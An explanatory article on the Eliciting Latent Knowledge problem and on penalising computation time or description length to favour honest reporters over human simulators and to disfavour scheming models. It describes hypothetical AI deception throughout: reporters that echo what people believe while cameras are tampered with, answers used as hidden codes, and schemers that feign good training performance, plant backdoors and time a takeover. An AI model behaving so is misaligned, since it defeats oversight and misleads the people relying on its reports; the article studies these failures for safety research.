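# Computation time and other measures of whether a model's behaviour has a simple explanation

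## The same answer from different mechanisms

Training adjusts a machine-learning model's weights, a large set of numbers, until its outputs score well on a collection of examples. The score, called the loss, depends only on the outputs, and lower is better. Many settings of the weights can give the same loss, even if they compute the outputs differently. Two models may therefore agree on every example anyone has checked but disagree on an unfamiliar one.

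AI safety researchers would like to know which kind of model they have. One idea is to prefer models whose good behaviour has a simple explanation. Nobody can measure that directly, so researchers have proposed measuring other quantities, such as computation time (the number of steps a model takes to produce its output), the length of a proof that the behaviour holds, and the size of the mechanisms that researchers find inside a network.

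Much of this work starts from a problem that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, published in December 2021. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents the problem as a story about a diamond.

### The vault and the two reporters

The diamond sits in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and devices that can trap or repel a thief. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the devices, so a trained model helps choose the actions. This model, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. A search procedure tries many sequences, people judge the predicted videos, and the vault executes the sequence whose video looks best.

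Some of those sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow. One might stop the thief. Another might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the real one is gone. In each case, the video would show what looks like the diamond still in place. Adding cameras makes such deception harder, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to depend on that, since a good enough planner might defeat the extra cameras too.

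The missing information should still exist somewhere in the predictor. If it correctly forecasts that a hacked camera will show a diamond, its internal computation must reflect the hack in some form. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second component, the reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on cases where they are confident of the answer, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will also answer correctly in cases they cannot judge. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting the reporter to do so.

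To see how it can fail, we need a picture of what happens inside the predictor. Christiano and colleagues use a Bayes net, a diagram of quantities joined by arrows. An arrow from "the thief cuts the wire" to "the screen goes dark" means that the probability of the screen going dark depends on whether the thief cut the wire. Each quantity has probabilities for its values given the quantities that point to it, and together these determine the probability of every combination of values. Inference means filling in the observed values and computing the probabilities of the rest. Christiano and colleagues concede that real predictors are messier, but they want a training method that works even if the predictor is this tidy.

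In the story, the predictor and the human labellers have different Bayes nets. The predictor's net might have an entry for what occupies each point in space, while the human net has a single entry for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The reporter can then work in two ways.

A direct translator converts the predictor's entries into human ones. It finds the point in space that holds the diamond, checks which human category that point falls under, and answers accordingly. A human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

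On an honest video the two agree. They part when different events produce the same footage, as a table in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* lays out for the question about the pedestal:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | A diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| The diamond goes, and the camera hides it | A diamond | "Yes" | "No" |

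The forum post *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* attributes the human simulator's problem to its structure and warns against reading it as a liar, since it need not aim to please people. The human simulator belongs to a larger family of reporters that work out answers themselves instead of using what the predictor has already computed. Any of them can do well on questions that people can answer and then fail on harder ones because they aren't capable enough.

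Christiano and colleagues also give a version without diamonds, which has the advantage that both reporters can be written as short programs. The world is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor's internal state is a set of possible histories of the whole grid, each with a probability. People in this world cannot see cells, only counts of live cells over large blocks, and they infer objects from those counts. One of their objects, type D, has size five and moves diagonally. To find the probability that a D is at a certain place at a certain time, the direct translator looks up the cell pattern that makes a D and adds up the probabilities of all histories with that pattern in that place. The human simulator turns each history into counts, infers from them which objects a person would think were there, and averages the results.

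### Why more training data leaves the tie in place

If the human labels contain no mistakes, both reporters answer every training question correctly, so they have identical loss. Mistakes give the human simulator lower loss, because it reproduces them and the direct translator is penalised for answering correctly.

Christiano and colleagues considered, on paper, several ways to collect data that might distinguish the direct translator from a reporter that imitates a human observer. In one, a person operates the vault, deliberately tries to fool an observer, and then labels the video herself. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person might think of. If the operator exploits flaw 9 and the observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90, a reporter that imitates the observer gets the answer wrong, while the direct translator gets it right. But an imitator that checks all hundred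 flaws also gets every one of these cases right, even though it would miss an attack that uses a physical effect in the camera's memory chips that no person understands.

Giving the operator AI assistants lets people label a wider range of attacks, but the bad reporter can also answer correctly across that wider range. One can always imagine a reporter that reasons as well as the best-informed people could, and fails on whatever the predictor has learned beyond that. The predictor learns by gradient descent, and nothing guarantees that people, even with help, can come to understand the same things with a similar amount of computation.

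This argument is about what could happen. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they find one plausible case that defeats it, and they leave open which of the two reporters gradient descent would find. In small artificial worlds, it may well find the good one. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposes some grid-world versions of the problem and says there is very little reason to expect the human simulator to be easier to learn in them. But both reporters still fit the training answers equally well, so something other than those answers has to determine which one is learned.

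A regulariser might. This is a penalty that researchers add to the training loss in order to favour some solutions among those that fit the data equally well. Training then minimises

total = question-answering loss + λ × penalty,

where λ is a positive number that sets how much the penalty counts. With equal losses, the reporter with the smaller penalty has the smaller total, whatever the value of λ. A penalty that depended only on the training answers would come out the same for both. It has to depend on the reporter's weights or on the steps of its computation, and there the two do differ, since one contains a translation between two nets and the other contains a working model of human inference.

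Researchers could penalise description length, the number of bits needed to write something down in a fixed language. Training code would use a rough substitute, such as the sum of the squared weights. Researchers could also penalise the time the reporter takes to answer. Either quantity would be a proxy for whether the reporter reads its answers off the predictor, which researchers cannot measure directly.

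### Bob says "Paris"

All this assumes that one output can have two different reasons behind it, and that the difference is a matter of fact. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a person. Alice asks Bob for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris". Normally he says it because he learned it in school, remembers it and is inclined to answer honestly. Now suppose someone has replaced the part of Bob's brain that recalls facts with a tiny machine, which computes the answer and stimulates his neurons so that he says "Paris". Alice hears the same answer, but it is plainly false that Bob gave it because he learned it in school. We can tell this without knowing in detail how ordinary recall works.

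They do not count every hidden difference. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10 and he says "7". Tiny machines may again have tipped one of his neurons, but in this case Christiano and colleagues would accept "it was random" as an answer, because people have no fuller explanation of why he said 7 that the machines could make false.

The mechanism of a behaviour is the set of internal steps that produce it. In one version of Bob it is recall, and in the other it is the implanted device. An explanation, or reason, is an account of why the behaviour holds. It differs from the program that produces the behaviour, because someone can have every line of a program and still not see why its output always has some feature.

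An explanation in this sense also leaves out where the model came from. One explanation for why the predictor shows a steady diamond in frame after frame is that people trained it to match reality and real diamonds stay put, which ARC calls the teleological explanation. A mechanistic explanation uses only the weights and the inputs. If the predictor simulates physics in detail, the mechanistic explanation might be that the camera picks up light from a stable arrangement of atoms, so the image stays the same. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image is still steady, but that explanation no longer applies, because the arrangement of atoms changed and the image matches only because the robber took care to make it match. ARC says in the same post that it does not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation", and that the post is largely a case for looking for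 one.

The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives a cleaner example from arithmetic. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime. It picks a random a smaller than n, computes aⁿ, and passes n if dividing aⁿ by n leaves a remainder of a. Every prime passes for every choice of a, and so do a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers. A number n with no repeated prime factor passes for every a exactly when p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime p that divides n. This is trivial when n is prime, because the only such p is n itself. For 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, it holds because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560. The test gives the same output in both cases, but a prime passes because it is prime, while 561 passes because of several coincidences.

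Better tests can separate primes from Carmichael numbers, but mathematicians found them long after the Fermat test. ARC worries that honest and tampered footage could likewise both pass in a predictor, with no efficient way to tell them apart. In that case no regulariser would help, because there would be no direct translator for training to find. ARC conjectures that an efficient test always exists when the mechanisms are different enough. The post gives about a 20% chance that some formal version of this is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

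An everyday example from language models is a story character who gets a fact wrong. The model may lack the fact, or it may have the fact and represent the character as ignorant. Researchers have also built such cases on purpose. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* describes "quirky" models, which the group trained to answer as accurately as possible when a prompt begins with "Alice:" and to follow a fixed but unreliable rule when it begins with "Bob:" (not the Bob mentioned above). The rule is sometimes right, and then both prompts get the same correct answer by different mechanisms. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Mark Xu described the general aim as noticing when a system uses an unusual mechanism, even if its behaviour looks normal.

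Artificial cases of this kind have a weakness as evidence. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) objects that researchers have tested their methods on models that nobody had built to resist them. The original problem is still open, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) introduces it using the same terms, "direct translator" and "human simulator".

### What "simple" can describe

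Researchers who hope that good behaviour has a simple source may mean that the program is simple, that its run is simple, or that its output has some property for a simple reason. A program is simple if it has a short description, and its run is simple if it takes few steps.

It is harder to define what makes a reason simple. Christiano and colleagues suggest treating a reason as a way of verifying that a model probably has some property. One such property is that a diamond in the room at minute 10 is usually still there at minute 11. One can always verify this by running the whole model on many inputs, a reason they label "just because". But if one neuron represents the diamond being in the room at minute 10, another represents it being there at minute 11, and a large weight connects them, then that connection explains the pattern, given some facts about how active the two neurons usually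 are. This holds however large the rest of the model is.

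## Penalising a reporter for its computation time

Researchers cannot yet score how simple a reason is, but they can measure how long a reporter takes to answer. To penalise that time, training code asks the reporter a question, times the answer and adds the result to the loss:

total = answer loss + λ × time taken.

Christiano and colleagues write this out as pseudocode with λ set to 0.1. Real training code would calculate the time from the network's architecture and the input rather than measure it with a clock, because gradient descent needs a quantity that varies smoothly with the weights. The weights also have to affect how long the reporter runs. A network that passes every question through the same layers takes the same time whatever its weights are, so the penalty would have no effect.

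The size of λ matters when the labels contain mistakes, which the human simulator copies. Suppose the mistakes add e to the direct translator's loss per question, and it answers each question faster by a time t. The direct translator then has the lower penalised loss only if λt is greater than e. Researchers can't fix this by making λ very large, because a reporter that says "yes" to everything takes almost no time and would then have a lower penalised loss than both.

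### Why a penalty on length fails first

Before turning to computation time, Christiano and colleagues consider penalising a reporter's description length. The human simulator's model of people has to include every concept they use and the relations between them, while the direct translator needs only a rule for finding each concept inside the predictor. Penalising the squared weights or stopping training early might therefore favour the translator.

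The gap looks even wider if researchers train a reporter to answer a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The translator then needs rules for only a few concepts, while the human simulator still needs the entire human model.

However, the length of the translation depends on the predictor, while the length of the human model depends only on people. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. If the predictor represents the world as solid objects, the answer is fairly easy to translate. If it represents molecules instead, the translator needs rules for getting from molecules to people, and these rules are longer for atoms and longer still for physical fields. At some point the rules take more bits than the human model, and the penalty favours the human simulator even on this one question.

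Christiano and colleagues admit that the example isn't realistic, and that it can't go on forever because the physical world has finite complexity. But the insides of existing networks already look complicated enough that a translation could be very long.

### What the predictor has already worked out

Penalising computation time might seem to fail in the same way. If the predictor's net has 10¹³ nodes, answering almost any question could require looking at a huge number of them, which is slow even if the work at each node is trivial.

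The difference is that the human simulator's running time may also grow. Going from causes to effects in a Bayes net is easy, because you can start at the top and pick a value for each node in turn. Going from a video back to its causes is much harder, because many different histories could have produced the same footage. The human simulator has to make this backward inference in the human net, and has to do it as well as it can to match the answers of a well-informed person. If the problem is hard enough, this can take any amount of computation.

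The predictor has already done inference to forecast the video. The direct translator can read off the results, while the human simulator has to do its own inference from the footage. If bigger predictors solve harder inference problems, the inference the translator avoids may grow along with the work of translating.

It is less clear that anything similar could keep making the human simulator longer. A reporter that simulates people with AI assistants would need more bits than one that simulates people today, because people with assistants would know more. But a description of the best human understanding may have a maximum length, whereas one can always set a harder inference problem.

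### When human inference is cheap

Penalising computation time helps only if the training questions are hard to answer from the video. If the human simulator could do exact inference with little computation, its running time would no longer depend on the predictor, and with a large enough predictor, translation would be slower than human simulation.

Christiano and colleagues think exact inference is infeasible in general. The world contains exponentially hard problems, and recovering the text of an encrypted message is an extreme example. But the human simulator only has to solve the problems that affect its training answers. Putting encrypted messages in the training set wouldn't help, because the predictor probably couldn't read them either, so the direct translator would have no answer to look up.

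A useful training question therefore has an answer that people know and the predictor has worked out, but that takes a lot of computation to infer from the footage and the actions. Translating what the predictor has worked out must also be a good way to save that computation. Otherwise training may produce a human simulator with a few shortcuts. Christiano and colleagues have no general method for finding such questions. If they had to build a system today, they would ask highly skilled labellers to invent them case by case.

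They still see "much more hope" in this approach than in the methods they tried earlier, because they can't rule out that a clever dataset would give the translator a large enough advantage. They leave that question to further research. *Musings on the Speed Prior*, a forum post about ranking programs with a penalty for running time, quotes this passage and builds on their optimism.

### A larger Game of Life

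The Game of Life version of the problem shows how training with a computation-time penalty could produce the human simulator. Suppose the objects people infer from their block counts are much larger than the five-cell type D, and one of them has N cells.

The direct translator checks whether this object is at a certain place by comparing every cell there with the object's pattern, so its work grows in proportion to N. The human simulator only has to check which histories of objects fit the counts. Christiano and colleagues assume that people who live among larger objects also make coarser observations, so the human simulator's work grows more slowly than N. They also assume that obtaining the counts takes little computation, which seems fair, since the predictor has to compute them anyway to predict them.

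Suppose, for illustration, that the direct translator takes N steps and the human simulator takes 1,000√N, where the factor of 1,000 stands for everything that makes human inference computationally demanding. The two take the same number of steps when √N = 1,000, or N = 1,000,000.

| Cells in the object (N) | Direct translator's steps | Human simulator's steps | Smaller time penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
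| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | Direct translator |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Equal |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 10,000,000 | Human simulator |

If human inference took ten times as much computation, the crossing point would only move to N = 100,000,000. As long as the human simulator's computation time grows more slowly than N and the other reporter's grows in proportion to N, the human simulator gets the smaller penalty for a large enough object.

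A penalty on description length also fails here. The translator has to store the full pattern, which takes space proportional to N, while the space needed for the rules of how objects move and collide grows more slowly. Both penalties therefore fail in this small world, but the example assumes that human inference stays easy. The result could be different in a world where people's inference problems kept getting harder.

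### How the cost of translation grows

If a translator took 0.1% of the predictor's computation, its computation time would grow without limit as the predictor grew. A penalty on computation time could therefore favour a human simulator whose computation time is fixed, even though the translator would add little to the computation the predictor already needs.

Translation may not take much more computation than prediction when a question is about a fact the predictor uses to improve its forecasts. Some part of the predictor must be able to use that fact, and the reporter could copy that part and add whatever information about human concepts it needs. Other questions need a further calculation. For example, the predictor may represent the positions of the diamond and the walls without computing whether the diamond is inside the walls. That calculation is short, but others could be arbitrarily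 long. Researchers can limit the extra computation by choosing a finite list of questions in advance.

The forum post *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* argues that a penalty on time does not necessarily favour reusing the predictor's net. The result depends on details such as whether the penalty applies to the depth of a circuit, meaning the longest chain of steps that must run one after another. A speed prior also weighs the length of the reporter, so the human simulator could win unless researchers balance length against time very carefully.

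In the Game of Life, it makes a large difference whether the penalty is on depth or total work. Comparing a million cells with a pattern takes a million comparisons, but a circuit can make them all at once and then combine the results in pairs, which takes about 20 more rounds. A penalty on depth would therefore hardly depend on the size of the object. But human inference can also run partly in parallel, so this alone doesn't show that the penalty would favour the translator.

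### Comparing answers across inputs

Checking a reporter's answers against each other might provide the hard problems that the time penalty depends on. If a reporter processes each input separately, every answer can be believable while thousands of them together show an odd pattern.

Christiano and colleagues give a numerical example in which repeatedly reading one location in the camera's memory can corrupt the camera. The predictor has learned this, so it assigns a 49% chance of tampering when the repeated reading occurs. A person who can see the repeated reading but doesn't know what it does assigns 1%. Both assign a 1% chance that the vault stops the thief. The probability that the diamond will look safe is therefore about 50% for the predictor and about 2% for the person.

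The human simulator takes its videos from the predictor, so the diamond looks safe in half of them. For each of these, it has tampering and a successful defence as explanations, which a person would find equally likely. Over all the cases with repeated reading, it gives about a 25% chance of tampering and a 25% chance that the diamond is safe, but almost no chance of both. If the two events were independent, both would happen about 6% of the time. The direct translator gives a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the diamond is safe, and both happen about 0.5% of the time, as expected if the events were independent. Researchers could penalise the strange correlation that the human simulator produces.

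A bad reporter could adjust its answers to hide the correlation, but to choose the direction of the adjustment, it has to know whether people expect the diamond to look safe too often or too rarely. The obvious way to find out is to run the full predictor on many inputs, which would take so much time that honest translation might be faster.

But the bad reporter may not need the full predictor. If the predictor's net is a trillion times the size of the human net, a model only twice the size of the human net might be good enough to find people's mistakes, and the reporter could run it many times using less computation than translation would. Christiano and colleagues call their argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight", and they think some check may still give translation a large advantage.

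### Charging for the predictor's work as well

So far the penalty has counted only the reporter's own time. The predicted video is the last thing that the predictor computes, and it seems suspicious for a reporter to wait for it. The direct translator should be able to use the earlier results about the diamond itself. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider a penalty on everything that has to happen before the reporter can answer:

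penalty = predictor's time to compute what the reporter reads + reporter's own time.

Both parts are necessary. If the reporter's own time were not penalised, it could read only the inputs and repeat the predictor's whole computation. The pseudocode handles both parts together by giving the reporter the starting inputs and the random numbers that the predictor used, then timing everything the reporter computes from them. A late, or "downstream", result is penalised more because the reporter has to compute all the steps that lead up to it. This is similar to attaching a question-answering part to every layer of a network and preferring the earliest one that works.

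Suppose a thief puts a fake picture in front of the camera and takes the diamond. Later the picture tears, and anyone watching can see that something is wrong. If the predictor works through events in order, the direct translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The human simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the picture will tear, because that determines what a person would believe.

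This gives the translator an advantage when the truth is available before the evidence. But the evidence can also be available first. If each further step of prediction takes a lot of computation, a reporter can save time by looking for an argument that already settles the answer. An honest reporter would stop and answer "yes" once it had a good argument that the diamond will be in the room. A faster reporter could also stop when it had a good argument that a person will *believe* the diamond is there. If this ever saves time on the training questions, training may favour the faster reporter.

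The penalty on late variables can favour the wrong answer. A more careful thief might first hack the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond, then steal the diamond only if he can do so without leaving a clue. Just after the hack, it is already clear that a person watching won't notice a theft, but not whether one will happen. The faster reporter answers that the diamond is safe and stops there, while an honest reporter has to continue until the predictor has worked out whether the thief steals it.

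### What the prize entries added

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ideas on ELK. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Most proposals explored approaches ARC had already considered, and ARC gave prizes to those that escaped every counterexample it had published. Several winning proposals tried to make honest answers easier to compute than dishonest ones, and ARC described a new counterexample to each.

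Some entrants limited what the reporter could read. A penalty on how many of the predictor's internal values a reporter reads might separate the human simulator, which needs the predicted video, from the direct translator, which needs the results that led to it. If the reporter chooses what to read as it goes along, the careful thief is a problem again, because a few values may be enough to predict what a person will believe but not to tell what happened.

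If researchers choose in advance which values to hide, even a direct translator may be unable to answer. The predictor might store its knowledge as a list of sentences in some internal language, in the order it derived them, so researchers couldn't know beforehand where the sentence about the diamond will be. Hiding values at random doesn't help either if the human simulator needs far fewer values than the direct translator, since almost any selection that leaves enough for translation will also leave enough for human simulation.

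Other entrants proposed compressing the predictor's state into a short code from which a reporter could still answer a large set of questions. But the shortest code might come from human simulation, which would compute how likely a person would find each combination of answers and give shorter codes to the likelier combinations. Such a code leaves out everything that means nothing to people, so it can be shorter than any code that allows translation.

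The bad reporter's weakness is the amount of computation it needs. Its most direct method requires a list of every possible world, and the Alignment Research Center isn't sure that an approximation that needs little computation exists in general. It expects the best practical compressor to use something like translation in some places and something like human simulation in others. This counterexample therefore leaves honesty in a stronger position than most of the others do.

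A popular proposal rewarded the reporter if its answers helped a second AI, with limited computing power, to guess the predictor's internal values. A dishonest reporter could encode those values in its choice of words, or in invented answers to questions that people can't check. Restricting the wording and checking the answers for consistency would make such a code much harder to compute. But some facts, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon, have no effect on anything people observe, so the reporter could use its answers about them as a code without contradicting itself. Researchers could drop questions that obviously have nothing to do with the vault, but tampering creates similar facts about the vault itself, because it stops what happens there from affecting what people see.

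One entry had the predictor pass some of its work to a second AI that reasons in human terms. An accurate description of the situation would let this AI do useful inference and save the predictor some time, but an invented description could save more. It might include a computer in the room that is running exactly the calculation the predictor needs, and whose output determines what happens next. The second AI would then spend its effort on that calculation, and its picture of the room would be almost unrelated to the real one.

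Another idea was to begin with a very simple predictor, for which translation may well be the fastest way to answer, and make it more complex in small steps. At each step, researchers would penalise only the change in the reporter, in the hope that updating an honest reporter is always easier than replacing it. This could fail if the predictor starts to represent the world in a completely different way, for instance as moving objects as well as cells. The reporter would then need a whole new translation at once, even if the new representation contributed very little to the forecasts at first. Adding a human simulator for the new representation might be simpler.

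### Honesty as an ingredient

A method might still work even if the fastest reporter is dishonest. In the case of the careful thief, the fast reporter searches for an argument that the diamond is in the room, which requires some form of translation. It goes wrong because it also accepts an argument about what people will believe. Christiano and colleagues think that training a reporter that contains a direct translator, even one mixed with other shortcuts, would solve the hardest part of the problem.

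If researchers knew the shortcuts, they could supply them ready-made and search for the translator that gives the lowest penalised loss when combined with them. They could then remove the shortcuts and use the translator alone. But they generally won't know which shortcuts work, because that depends on the predictor, the human model and the training questions.

They suggest imitative generalization for this. This proposed method searches for information that helps people, with AI assistance, to do a task well. Here the task would be to score as well as possible under the penalised loss. The information might include a translation from the predictor's concepts to human ones, and tricks for answering faster. The same people could then use the translation to answer truthfully and ignore the tricks.

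Christiano and colleagues think it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that better penalties could make the typical bad reporter depend on translation in this way. The method also requires the information in a form that people can use, and that form may be harder to find than a network that exploits the information.

They would use time penalties in practice even without a guarantee. They would train many reporters with different penalties on time and length, and treat an action as suspect if any reporter reports tampering. Only one reporter then has to catch a given problem, and a penalty that accidentally favours the human simulator doesn't affect the other reporters. They think this might work when the main difficulty is translating between two models of the world, but that it would almost certainly fail for large models that run a search or learning process of their own.

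## Preferring fast programs when models may hide their goals

Researchers have also proposed penalising computation time to avoid training models that hide their goals. A model might acquire a goal that its developers never intended and work out that training will change it unless it scores well. It would then score well for the sake of that goal, and could stop once it no longer had to. Joe Carlsmith calls such a model a schemer in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023). A schemer has to use computation to reason about its situation as well as its task, so training that favours fast programs might avoid producing one. How much this helps depends on how training weighs running time against program length.

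### Bits against steps

The Solomonoff prior weights each program by the probability of producing it with coin flips, one per bit. A given 100-bit program has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and each further bit halves the weight. The probability of some data is the sum of the weights of all the programs that print them. Running time doesn't affect the weights. *The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) points out that some data therefore get a high probability even though they are extremely hard to compute.

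Leonid Levin's measure Kt counts time as well. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, give the definition:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of |p| + log₂ t(p, x) over all programs p that print x,

where |p| is the program's length in bits and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program. As a prior, this gives each program the weight 2^(−|p|) / t.

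Schmidhuber's own speed prior comes from a procedure that runs all programs in phases. In phase i, a program p of length |p| gets 2^(i−|p|) steps, so in phase 5 a 3-bit program gets four steps and a 5-bit program gets one. Filan and colleagues show that a program that takes t steps to produce the data gets a weight of 2^(−2|p|) / t, up to a constant factor, so length counts twice. Under either prior, the total probability of all data that no program can produce within t steps is at most proportional to 1/t.

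Suppose one program is 100 bits long and takes 2⁴⁰ steps, and another with the same output is 200 bits long and takes 2¹⁰ steps. At a billion steps per second, the short program runs for about 18 minutes and the long one for about a millionth of a second. The short program still has the lower Kt value, 140 compared with 210.

A linear penalty adds λ bits for every step. The totals are then 100 + λ × 2⁴⁰ for the slow program and 200 + λ × 2¹⁰ for the fast one, which are equal when λ is about 9 × 10⁻¹¹ bits per step. For larger λ, the fast program has the lower total.

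| Measure | 100 bits, 2⁴⁰ steps | 200 bits, 2¹⁰ steps | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 100 | 200 | Short program |
| Kt | 140 | 210 | Short program |
| Schmidhuber's prior (length counted twice) | 240 | 410 | Short program |
| Linear, λ = 10⁻¹¹ | 111 | 200 | Short program |
| Linear, λ = 10⁻¹⁰ | 210 | 200 | Fast program |

Nothing about the two programs determines the right value of λ, so whoever sets it decides which program wins.

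Measuring the size of a Boolean circuit removes the need to choose a rate for trading time against description length. A circuit is a network of logic gates without loops, and its size is its number of gates. Repeating a step takes another set of gates, so a long computation generally needs a large circuit. A small circuit also has a short description. Size therefore combines time and length at a fixed rate, though there is no clear reason this rate should be right for excluding schemers. Penalising depth alone wouldn't limit length, because a shallow circuit can still be enormous.

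### Why a hidden goal might take extra time

Favouring short programs could make schemers more likely. Evan Hubinger argues in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that the shortest program for a complex enough task is probably an optimiser, a program that searches for ways to achieve some goal. The shortest optimisers have very simple goals, few of which people would want. But an optimiser with almost any goal could benefit from passing training.

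Paul Christiano, one of the people who posed the problem of the diamond vault, conjectured that speed is different, and that the fastest way to solve a problem doesn't involve deception. If a model goes through complicated reasoning to decide whether it should do its task well, a faster model could simply start from the answer "yes". The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A schemer has to work out that good performance serves its goal, and it has to check whether the time has come to act on that goal.
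2. This reasoning doesn't improve its performance, so another program could leave it out and do equally well in less time.
3. When two programs do equally well, a speed prior favours the one that takes less time.
4. A speed prior therefore favours the program without the hidden goal.

Carlsmith adds that some schemers sabotage their work during training, for example by putting backdoors into code, and these schemers need extra effort to avoid getting caught. Deception generally takes this kind of effort. An innocent person can remember what they did on the night of a murder, while the murderer has to invent a story and keep it consistent.

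How training measures time also matters. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (Paul Colognese, 2022) compares a limit on the longest run with a penalty on the average run. Suppose an honest program takes 1,000 steps on hard inputs and 200 on easy ones, and half of the inputs are easy. A schemer that spends 300 extra steps only on the easy inputs never takes more than 1,000, so the limit doesn't affect it. But its average is 750 steps instead of 600, so a penalty on the average would count against it.

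### Lookup tables

Even if the argument is right, the fastest program may be useless on new inputs. If training selected only for speed, it would often produce a lookup table, which lists the training inputs with the right answer next to each. A table has no hidden goal, but it can't answer an input that isn't on the list.

Ordinary programs can have a milder version of this problem. Suppose a model has to predict how 1,000 balls bounce in a box, and in the training data each ball only hits the ten that started nearest to it. Checking every pair of balls takes 499,500 comparisons, while checking a stored list of neighbours takes at most 10,000. The program that checks every pair is shorter, but a strong speed prior favours the stored list, which fails once the balls mix.

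More varied training data would help, because the program with the list would then make mistakes during training. Colognese suggests testing programs on other kinds of input as well. A commenter on *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* replied that most programs that passed would still be tables, with just enough extra entries for the tests.

Counting length as well as time works better, at least in theory. A table of n symbols generally takes about n bits. But if a fixed program can compute the sequence in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n), the sequence's Kt complexity grows only with the logarithm of n. Filan and colleagues prove that the number of errors a predictor based on the Kt prior makes on such a sequence also grows only logarithmically.

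If a program can estimate a random sequence's probabilities in polynomial time, the Kt predictor's expected extra loss, compared with a predictor that knows the true probabilities, grows no faster than √(n log n). Nobody could use these predictors directly, because even Schmidhuber's version can take exponential time to compute, and the upper limit for the Kt version is doubly exponential.

### Combining speed with simplicity

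Counting both program length and computation time could also help against schemers, as three simplified programs illustrate. The direct program stores the training goal and pursues it. A slow schemer stores only a very simple goal of its own, so on every input it must work out that it should do well in training and what the training goal is. A fast schemer stores both goals and a test for whether training has ended, and pursues the training goal until the test is positive.

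The fast schemer is longer than the direct program because it stores an extra goal and a test, and slower because it has to run the test. The direct program therefore scores better however we weigh length in bits against running time in steps. The slow schemer may be shorter than the direct program, so which of those two scores better may depend on the weighting.

Suppose the slow schemer is 1,000 bits shorter than the direct program, the task itself takes a billion steps and the schemer's extra reasoning takes a million more. With a linear penalty, the direct program scores better if λ is more than 1,000 bits divided by a million steps, or 0.001 bits per step. But at that rate, the billion steps of ordinary work add a million bits to the penalty. A program could store almost a million bits of ready-made answers and still score better if that let it skip most of the work, so the penalty again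 favours lookup tables unless the inputs are too varied for a table of that size.

Kt favours tables less than the linear penalty does, but it also barely penalises the hidden reasoning. Going from 1,000 million steps to 1,001 million adds log₂ 1.001, or about 0.0014 bits. The reasoning would have to double the running time to add one bit. In this example, the schemer wins under Kt, and any linear penalty that makes it lose also makes large tables worthwhile.

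### Carlsmith's estimate for a neural network

Carlsmith makes a similar comparison for a hypothetical neural network that passes each input once through 1,000 layers and takes fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence. If deciding to do well in training takes ten steps, and the network can't start on the task until it has decided, the decision uses about 0.1% of its computation.

He then estimates how many parameters a schemer could save by having a simpler goal. Suppose a network has a trillion parameters and uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as "honesty". If it has at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes about a million parameters at most, or 0.0001% of the network.

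The real saving is probably much smaller, since a schemer also needs a concept of honesty to pass training. The schemer saves only the parameters that turn the concept into a goal. Carlsmith suggests thinking of these as a label that picks out one concept from all those the model has learned. If there were 2⁵⁰ concepts, a 50-bit label could pick out any of them, and it might take about 50 parameters.

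Carlsmith concludes that the extra reasoning probably hurts a schemer in training more than its simpler goal helps. This again depends on how training weighs computation against parameters. A schemer that uses an extra 0.1% of the computation and saves 0.0001% of the parameters has the advantage only if training values a given share of the parameters over 1,000 times as much as the same share of the computation. Carlsmith sees no reason to expect that. He also thinks both differences could easily be too small to matter compared with things like how early developers stop training.

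The extra reasoning could also take less time than he assumes. A network might do it in parallel with the task. A model with memory could work out once that it should do well in training and store that conclusion, although storing it would take up space. Gradient descent might then keep the conclusion and remove the goal that led to it.

The answer to whether the time has come to act is harder to store, because circumstances change. Carlsmith compares judging the right time to planning a coup in a state where the police watch everyone and constantly set traps. He finds it plausible that a model only somewhat more capable than people would need a lot of reasoning to be sure, though a far more capable model might do so easily.

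### When the fastest program runs a search

Hubinger's objection would apply even if the hidden reasoning took a lot of time. Suppose developers need one program for many tasks of the form "classify this image, given these labelled examples". The smallest circuit might contain a learning procedure that uses the examples to find a policy (a rule for choosing outputs) and then runs that policy.

Making the whole circuit as small as possible may not produce the fastest policy. The policy's own gates count towards the circuit's size, but so do any gates that help to find a faster policy, and these may outnumber the gates that the faster policy saves. A fast search is likely to find policies that are easy to reach, which tend to be simple, just as someone with ten minutes to write a program will use the first one that works. If simple policies often have hidden goals, the search may find a schemer.

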